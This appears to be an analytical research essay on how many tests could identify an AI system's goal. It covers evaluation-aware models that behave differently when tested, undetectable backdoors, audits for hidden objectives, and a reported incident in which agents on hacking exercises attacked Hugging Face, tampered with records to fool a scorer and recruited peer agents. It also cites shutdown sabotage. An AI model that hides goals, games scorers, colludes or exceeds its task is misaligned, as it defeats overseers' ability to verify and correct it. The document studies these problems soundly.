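Suppose a developer has a complete list of the goals a system could have, and each goal predicts what the system will do in any test. The number of tests needed to exclude the rivals depends on how long the list is and how many goals each test excludes. If a network could have either of two goals in each of 50 kinds of situation, the list has 2^50 goals. If goals are made of five features, each with one of eight strengths, it has 2^133 goals. If every parameter setting of the trillion-parameter network could have its own goal, it has 2^(1.6 × 10^13) goals.

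| Goals on the list | Tests if each one halves the list | Tests drawn at random | Tests in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^50 | 50 | 39,000 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 2^133 | 133 | 97,000 | 1.1 × 10^40 |
| 2^(1.6 × 10^13) | 1.6 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | About 2^(1.7 × 10^7) |

The random tests achieve less than the others. With 99% probability, they exclude every goal that wrongly predicts the system's behaviour in more than one case in 1,000, but rivals that are wrong less often may remain.

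### Tests that halve the list

A yes-or-no test is most useful when half the remaining goals predict "yes" and half predict "no", because either result then halves the list. Fifty such tests reduce 2^50 goals to one. Forty-nine tests can't always identify the goal, because 49 results have only 2^49 possible combinations. At one test per second, the 1.6 × 10^13 tests for the longest list would take about 500,000 years. If a few goals have nearly all the probability, the developer can leave out the rest and use fewer tests.

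With 50 kinds of situation, halving tests are easy to find. The developer tests the system once in each kind, and each result excludes half of the remaining combinations. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) proves a more general result for lists of yes-or-no rules. It applies when, for any two rules on the list, the list also contains the rule that answers "yes" exactly where those two disagree. Any test that excludes at least one remaining rival then excludes at least half of them.

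The set of possible goals is harder to halve when goals are made of features. If a goal consists of five features out of 34 million, a test that rules out half the possibilities would have to show, for example, whether the goal involves any of 4.4 million chosen features. If each test can cover only one feature, finding all five could take nearly 34 million tests.

Real tests can also give misleading results, since an agent whose goal is the coin may still fail to reach it. A test that gives the wrong result 10% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits of information. Identifying one goal among 2^133 would then take at least about 250 tests.

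### Tests drawn at random

A developer who can't work out which tests would halve the list can draw tests at random, for example from records of how people use the system. If a goal's predictions are wrong in more than a fraction ε of such cases, its probability of passing one random test is below 1 − ε. Its probability of passing n independent tests is below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).

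If the list H contains |H| goals, the probability that any goal this inaccurate survives is less than |H| × e^(−εn). To keep that probability below δ, it is enough to run

n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

tests. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the list of 2^133 goals requires (92.2 + 4.6)/0.001, or about 97,000 tests. The length of the list matters only through its logarithm. A list of 2^133 goals is about 10^25 times as long as a list of 2^50, but needs only two and a half times as many tests.

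A developer who only wants to know whether the system follows the intended goal in at least 99.9% of cases can ignore the rivals. The formula gives about 4,600 tests when the list contains a single goal. The other 92,000 or so are needed only if the developer wants to pick any surviving goal from the list after seeing the results. A bound on the goal space is therefore less useful here than it may seem, because the most obvious check doesn't depend on it.

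A rival that makes a wrong prediction in one case in 10,000 will often survive all of these tests, and the rare cases may be the ones that matter. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the failures in the other 0.1% are more informative because a safety claim has to rule them out. Rare failures also add up, as Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. A system that handles ten million requests a day and departs from its intended goal in 0.1% of them does so 10,000 times a day. Reducing ε to one in a billion would raise the number of tests for 2^133 goals to about 97 billion.

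The formula also covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests. For example, no number of CoinRun levels with the coin at the end can rule out the goal of reaching the end of the level. Similarly, records of how people use a language model might include no case in which the model could disable monitoring.

### Rivals that differ in one case

Now suppose that each rival behaves exactly as the intended goal would, except on one input, which is different for each rival. Each test then excludes at most one rival, so excluding 2^133 of them takes about 10^40 tests. At a billion tests per second, that would take about 3 × 10^23 years. The random-test formula still gives 97,000 tests for this list, because its guarantee doesn't cover rivals that are almost always right.

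There are only about 2^(1.7 × 10^7) prompts of a million tokens, too few for each rival on the longest list to have its own. But the network has room to store any one of those prompts as the trigger for different behaviour, so in the worst case the developer would have to test every prompt.

Goldman and Kearns developed a way to measure how much the choice of tests can help. They imagine a teacher who picks examples of a rule so that any learner whose answers fit them must have the right rule. A developer trying to confirm a goal has the same task of finding tests such that every rival fails at least one. The teaching dimension of a list of rules is the fewest tests that can confirm the hardest rule on it. It can't exceed the number of rivals, since one test per rival is always enough.

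The list of one-input exceptions reaches this maximum only because it includes the intended goal. A developer can confirm any rival with one test, on the input where it differs from the intended goal. Goldman and Kearns prove that, for every list with the maximum teaching dimension, removing one particular rule lowers the teaching dimension to 1. A developer may therefore need 10^40 tests to show that a system has no exception, but only one to show that it has a particular exception.

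At the other extreme, suppose a level contains 1,024 different objects and the agent can take only one. Each goal on the list is to get a different one of these objects. If the agent takes the coin, that one result excludes all 1,023 rivals.

A few tests can be enough to eliminate the rivals, even from an enormous list. Suppose a system acts only when certain features are all present, and these could be any combination of the 34 million features in a dictionary. There are then 2^34,000,000 possible rules. If the intended rule requires five features, six tests can confirm it. The developer first presents a situation with only those five features. If the system acts, it doesn't require any other feature. The developer then removes each of the five in turn, and if the system stops acting every time, it requires all five.

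This works because every rule on the list has the same simple form. If rules can also require a feature to be absent, such as a sign of monitoring, confirming the rule takes seven tests. The system should act in two of them, and each feature outside the rule has to be present in one of the two and absent in the other. At least one of these two situations would therefore contain about 17 million features or more, and nobody could build it. Rules with alternatives, such as "act if A and B are present, or if C, D and E are", need at most one test per condition and one per alternative, which makes seven here. But Goldman and Kearns stress that the learner must know the number of alternatives. Otherwise, the tests can't exclude an extra alternative that applies only in a rare situation.

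The number of tests also depends on whether the developer already suspects a particular goal. Suppose an agent fetches a coin only if it lies within a certain distance, and the limit could be any whole number of squares from 0 to 1,023. A developer who suspects that the limit is 400 can confirm it with two tests, at 400 and 401 squares. A developer with no guess can find it in ten tests by halving the range each time. If the distances were chosen at random, it would take about 1,500 tests on average to include both 400 and 401. Zhu (2012) makes the same comparison for thresholds in general in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*. After n examples, the error is around 1/n if the examples are random and around 1/2^n if the learner chooses them, while a teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples.

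If the distance can be any real number, no finite number of tests can determine the limit exactly. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) notes that some infinite lists have a VC dimension of only 1 but contain no rule that finitely many tests can confirm.

Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest set of tests is equivalent to set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible so that together they include every item. The items here are the rivals, and each test corresponds to the set of rivals it excludes. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the minimum. Always picking the test that excludes the most remaining rivals takes at most about 93 times the minimum number of tests for 2^133 rivals, and this factor grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals. But the method has to work through the list of rivals, and 2^133 is too many to list.

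### Behaviour that depends on being tested

A system may also behave differently when it is tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what tests can show in that case. An evaluation is a finite procedure in which the evaluator sees how the system behaves in a limited set of interactions. An alignment hypothesis specifies how it behaves in every possible interaction. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal correlated with the evaluation, such as the wording of its instructions, even if it doesn't recognise the signal as a sign of a test. A hypothesis is verifiable if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for everything the evaluator could observe.

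The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only finitely many interactions.
- Under some of the hypotheses, behaviour can depend on the signal.
- At least two hypotheses agree on every interaction in the evaluation and disagree on others.

The evaluation can't distinguish those two hypotheses, because both give the same probability to every interaction the evaluator might see. Passing it shows only that the true hypothesis is one of those under which the system would pass.

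The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on every test, the tests can't distinguish them, even if neither depends on a signal, as with the two CoinRun goals. Santos-Grueiro defends the assumption by saying that the set of possible hypotheses for a large language model is rich enough to contain such pairs, which seems reasonable. The signal is a reason why running more tests may not help, since every new test may contain it too.

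In one simulation, agents crossed a grid with lava on it. The safe route always had visible guardrails in tests, but only half the time in normal use. One agent avoided the lava everywhere, while another took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In normal use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The random-test formula requires fewer than 100,000 tests even for 2^133 goals, but these tests did not come from the same distribution as normal use.

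Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can change between tests and normal use. Let I be the amount of information that the system's observations carry about which of the two it is in, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the two are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most

√(2I).

An unmistakable signal carries a full bit, which puts the limit above 1, so the limit excludes nothing. Guaranteeing that no probability differs by more than 0.001 requires I to be at most 5 × 10^-7 nats, less than a millionth of a bit, so developers would have to make their tests almost perfectly realistic.

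To show that a real language model can switch in this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer with one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described normal use. On new prompts with the same instructions, it gave the correct label every time. An evaluator who used only the evaluation instructions would never have seen the other label. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model gave the correct label in 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave no valid label in two-thirds of the cases, and almost always gave the evaluation label in the rest.

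Santos-Grueiro concludes that a preference for simple functions doesn't reliably prevent training from producing a model that behaves differently when tested. But the model was trained on examples of exactly this behaviour, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a model would learn it without such examples. The switch in behaviour was also fragile, and an evaluator who reworded the instructions would have noticed something odd.

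### Would a bound on the goal space help?

Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests might identify a system's policy if the hypotheses were severely restricted, for example to systems that can't represent their context. A proved bound on the number of goals wouldn't by itself provide such a restriction, because even if only two goals were possible, they could be ones that no evaluation will separate, such as "get the coin" and "get the coin in tests, and otherwise go to the end of the level".

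A limit on description length would help only if it excluded goals that depend on the signal. With 34 million features and eight strengths, describing a one-feature goal takes 28 bits, 25 for the feature and 3 for its strength. Describing a goal that switches between two of these, depending on whether a "this is a test" feature is active, takes 28 + 28 + 25 = 81 bits. A limit of 133 bits allows this. A limit of 80 bits would exclude it, along with every goal that has more than two features, probably including the intended one.

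A bound on the form of the goals would be more useful than a bound on their number. If someone proved that a system's goal couldn't depend on signs of testing, its behaviour in tests would be much better evidence of its goal, however many goals were possible. This seems hard to prove for a language model that reads and writes about tests, because it probably has a concept of being tested that its goal could refer to.

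### Checking every case by computer

Instead of running tests, a developer might try to prove that a system always behaves as intended. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that no program can correctly determine whether this is true for every possible AI model. If such a checking program existed, someone could build a model that runs the checker on the model's own code, then misbehaves if approved and behaves as intended if rejected, so the checker would be wrong either way. This is a case of Rice's theorem, which establishes the same limit for every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

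The proof depends on models that may run forever. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so if its input has at most L bits, we can in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and check every output. For the trillion-parameter network, L is 1.7 × 10^7. Melo and colleagues suggest that a workable check should involve something like 2^80 cases. At 17 bits per token, that covers prompts of up to four tokens, and checking all 2^80 cases at a billion per second would still take about 38 million years.

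Cleverer methods can check many inputs at once, but they also have limits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a transformer that reads a text and answers yes or no will say "yes" to any text. If "yes" stands for misbehaviour, a developer needs to know this. No program can always find the answer for idealised transformers and texts of any length. A program can if the length of the text is limited, but in general the problem is then at least as hard as satisfiability. A program can also always find the answer if the transformer uses a fixed number of bits per number, as real networks do, but for some transformers of this kind, the time any method takes grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

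In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to the argument that undecidability doesn't affect finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can in principle check a single finite system, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. But no program can certify every true claim about all finite systems, and none can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites its own code. A developer with one unchanging network doesn't need either guarantee, but one whose system keeps modifying itself would have to check each new version.

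Großmann points out that results of this kind concern the worst case and don't show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours in it that nobody else could feasibly detect.

Melo and colleagues also propose a way to guarantee acceptable outputs without knowing the network's goal. A second program checks each output and replaces any that fail with a safe default. This works whatever the network's goal is, provided the network always finishes and the second program detects every unacceptable output. The guarantee applies only to individual outputs, so an agent that acts in a long loop could still cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

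## Have audits managed to identify a model's goal by elimination?

Identifying a model's goal by elimination requires a complete list of possible goals, which people who audit real language models don't have. To test how well auditors do without one, researchers plant a goal in a model and ask investigators who haven't been told the goal to identify it.

### Looking for a planted goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the developers didn't intend, and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams who investigated the model found the objective. In a similar exercise, investigators had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and studying the models' inputs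 and outputs wasn't enough.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an attempt to automate the first game. A language model with tools for questioning and examining the target succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42% when many copies worked in parallel and the system combined their findings.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, for a total of 56 models. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Two kinds of further training taught the models not to confess. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others depend on the situation. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers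 from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It prompts the target and then makes ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. A run counts as a success if a third model, which is given the answer, judges any of the ten to be right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a method of steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
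| Chat, and summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and many replies that the target had to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat, and many messages that the target wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many pieces of plain text that the target had to continue | 58.0% |

The models that were hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and most of the extra tools made the results worse.

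These rates show how much harder the task is without a list of candidates. An investigator with the list of 14 behaviours could pick ten at random, without questioning the model, and include the right one 71% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues write that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right hypothesis.

In two successful audits, a clue suggested a hypothesis, which the investigator then confirmed. With ordinary chat, the investigator rarely noticed that the target model treated Anthropic researchers differently. But when the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. In the other audit, a sparse autoencoder found features related to AI regulation. The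 investigator then asked about AI policy and found the target's bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. The investigator did not work through a list of rival hypotheses and exclude them in either case.

The investigator sometimes misread useful clues. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The investigator read summaries that described this change but mistook it for sycophancy.

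Ready-made hypotheses could also hinder the investigator. The automated test conversations mostly involved opportunities for serious sabotage. With the summaries, the investigator more often found that a model deferred to users even when they were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them), but less often found a strong concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). It questioned the targets only about a third as often, and in half the runs it used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which wasn't one of the 14 behaviours.

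### What a known answer hides

Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the investigator knows there is something to find. The success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report a planted behaviour in a normal model. Most of the planted behaviours are habits, such as flattery or inventing citations, but a few look more like goals, including making the user emotionally attached and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

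Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of what a model represents. A planted behaviour may therefore be easier to find than a goal that develops gradually over a long training run. The experimenters could also describe each planted behaviour in one sentence. *From personas to intentions* raises the possibility that some motives can't be described in natural language, in which case no written list would include them.

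A known answer also tells the experimenters when to stop. Someone auditing a real model would still have to find out which of the ten predictions was right, if any. Suppose the rates for the best tool apply, so that the ten predictions have a total probability of 58%, and suppose they are equally likely. Further tests then exclude nine of them but say nothing about the tenth or about behaviours outside the list. The tenth has a probability of

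0.058 / (0.058 + 0.42),

or about 12%, although every listed rival is gone.

### Shortlists for real systems

Forecasters have listed goals that training might give a more capable system. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers Agent-3, an imagined system in a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Agent-3 can do the work of AI research engineers. The table gives his categories of goals and the probabilities that he and two colleagues assigned to them.

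| What Agent-3 might pursue | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals in its written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended, even where the specification differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, or that are useful for most goals, such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
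| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| One goal in some situations and another elsewhere | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals at once, weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Each figure is the probability that the category will feature prominently in an accurate account of Agent-3's behaviour. Several categories can feature prominently at once, which is why each person's figures for the first six add up to at least 250%. A 50% probability for "other goals" therefore doesn't mean a 50% probability that all the named categories are wrong.

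The list is exhaustive by definition, because "other goals" includes whatever the first five categories leave out. Kokotajlo's examples of other goals include those picked up from science fiction about AI and those the system reaches by its own moral reasoning. He argues that the vast majority of possible goals are in this category, but that for most of them it is hard to tell a plausible story about why a system would develop that particular one. These claims are compatible, because the first is about the number of goals in the category and the second is about how likely each one is.

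Even the named categories contain a great many possible goals. With six categories, there are 30 ways to pair one category of goal for normal use with a different one for special situations. If any of the 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary could trigger the switch, there are about a billion combinations, without counting the different goals within each category.

A shorter list comes from the behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025. It asks which motives would lead a system to act in ways that cause training to preserve those same motives. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives three prominent answers:

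- Fitness-seekers want to have influence once developers deploy the system, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges pursue a mixture of things that worked well in training, such as telling users what they want to hear.

One could argue from this that the list is complete, but only for motives that selection during training explains. Such a motive might be aimed at being preserved by training, at something that results from being preserved, or at something that leads to it. The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own goals, and that this might be the main cause of its motivations. It also expects AI systems to influence one another's motives during use, much as people do through culture. The "kludge" category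 is so flexible that it is partly a catch-all.

AuditBench's list of 14 is complete only by convention, since the experimenters decided what to plant.

### Why AI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to work out a motive that nobody had planted. OpenAI was running AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the exercises were scored, rather than to steal the answers, which was one obvious explanation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

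Each exercise required the agent to obtain a secret piece of data by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. About two days before the attack, the agents had already found a way to work out the secret data for any exercise. Many were confident that their exercise was impossible to solve as intended, so there was no proper solution to steal. They believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them if they had obtained the data without exploiting the intended weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, but an agent that believed this would have little use for the answer alone and could benefit greatly from information about the scorer.

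The two explanations predict different behaviour from an agent that already has the answer. An agent that only wanted answers would have no reason to keep searching, but these agents kept searching. Their written reasoning and messages also referred to the scorer.

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

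Many agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. METR thinks they did so because they expected the group's research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercises, which is evidence against the hypothesis that each agent cared only about its own score. However, some of them may not have been giving up much. The agents organising these experiments often recruited others that had little of their working budget left, and one message told an agent that it had no score to lose because it had already seen the secret data.

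METR's evidence has other limits. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, some incomplete, and relied heavily on AI systems it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse them. It also couldn't run the main model involved. A more direct test would be to tell new agents that nobody checks how they obtain the data, then see whether they still attack.

Even if METR is right about the scorer, the agents' more basic goals remain uncertain. Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges would all cheat on a test to get a higher score, according to the follow-up on behavioural selection. They would behave differently in other situations, for example if an agent could gain lasting power without raising its score. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances.

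### Goals nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls the danger of an incomplete list the problem of unconceived alternatives. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, he argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported a theory nobody had yet thought of just as well. He inferred that today's scientists are probably in the same position. Someone who has ruled out every goal on a shortlist may likewise have missed a goal that fits the evidence.

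Adding the hypothesis "some other goal" makes any list complete. This is known as a catch-all hypothesis, and the trouble with it is that it doesn't predict anything in particular. If I and O are the prior probabilities of the intended goal and the catch-all, and the evidence E has excluded the named rivals, the intended goal has a probability of

P(E | intended) × I / [P(E | intended) × I + P(E | other) × O].

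Nobody can calculate P(E | other), because it depends on goals that nobody has specified.

One reply is that P(E | other) doesn't need an exact value, because it can't be more than 1. Let I and O be the prior probabilities of the intended goal and the unknown goals. If the intended goal predicts the evidence with near certainty, its probability given that evidence is at least about I/(I + O), whatever the unknown goals are. A developer then needs only a good argument that O is small. For example, if I is 0.30, O can be at most about 0.016 for the intended goal's probability to reach 95%.

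This reply is mathematically correct, but it needs an argument that the number is small. Kokotajlo and his colleagues clearly don't regard "other goals" as negligible. The AuditBench results aren't encouraging either, since all ten predictions missed the planted behaviour 42% of the time, even with the best tool.

An audit can reduce the probability of the catch-all without anyone naming the goals in it. If the audit would probably have noticed an unlisted goal, finding nothing is evidence against all such goals at once. Suppose I is 0.30, O is 0.50, and the developer has already excluded named rivals worth the other 0.20. If the audit finds an unlisted goal with probability d and never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing the intended goal has a probability of

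0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50 × (1 − d)).

With no audit, this is 38%. It would rise to 59% if d were 58%, the best success rate in AuditBench, and to 44% if d were 22.2%, the rate for the hardest models. Reaching 95% would require an audit that finds about 97% of unlisted goals. Repeating the same audit might not be enough, because it may always miss the goals it missed the first time.

These success rates are only stand-ins for d. They measure how often one of ten predictions was right, and an investigator that always makes ten predictions never reports finding nothing. To estimate d properly, researchers would have to include models with no planted goal and let the investigator report finding nothing unusual.

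### Testing alternative explanations

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review studies that describe AI failures in human terms such as deception and self-preservation. They propose that researchers test plausible alternative explanations before attributing behaviour to such a cause, which does not require a complete list of alternatives.

In one study, models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when instructed to allow it. The study linked this to self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. Gupta and colleagues list four possible sources of behaviour like this: following unclear instructions, playing a role, using a rule such as "finish the task" that training had rewarded, and having a real internal goal.

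They make a similar point about emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, 5.88% of its coherent answers were still scored as misaligned. Low rates of misalignment after training on harmful data may therefore be partly an effect of unusual training in general. The measured rate for identical answers also varied from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model graded them and whether borderline scores counted.

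Gupta and colleagues distinguish between claims about a model's behaviour, the effects of that behaviour, and its causes. They ask researchers who make causal claims to change the suspected cause and check that the behaviour changes as predicted. By this standard, METR's conclusion about motive is a plausible hypothesis, supported mainly by records of what the agents did and wrote. That may be enough to act on, and Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation.

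Under their standard, researchers decide which alternatives are plausible, so an explanation that nobody has thought of will go untested. But the standard can still improve a shortlist that nobody can complete. *From personas to intentions* argues that most existing methods for studying AI personas don't look for evidence that would distinguish between competing motives.

None of these audits, forecasts or standards relies on a limit from parameter count, description length or computational depth. Limits from parameter count or description length would have helped little with AuditBench. Each planted behaviour fits in a sentence of about 20 tokens, or 340 bits, but that still leaves up to 2^340 possible sentences. The investigator did better when it had a hint about which to try, such as a target that kept inventing users from Anthropic.
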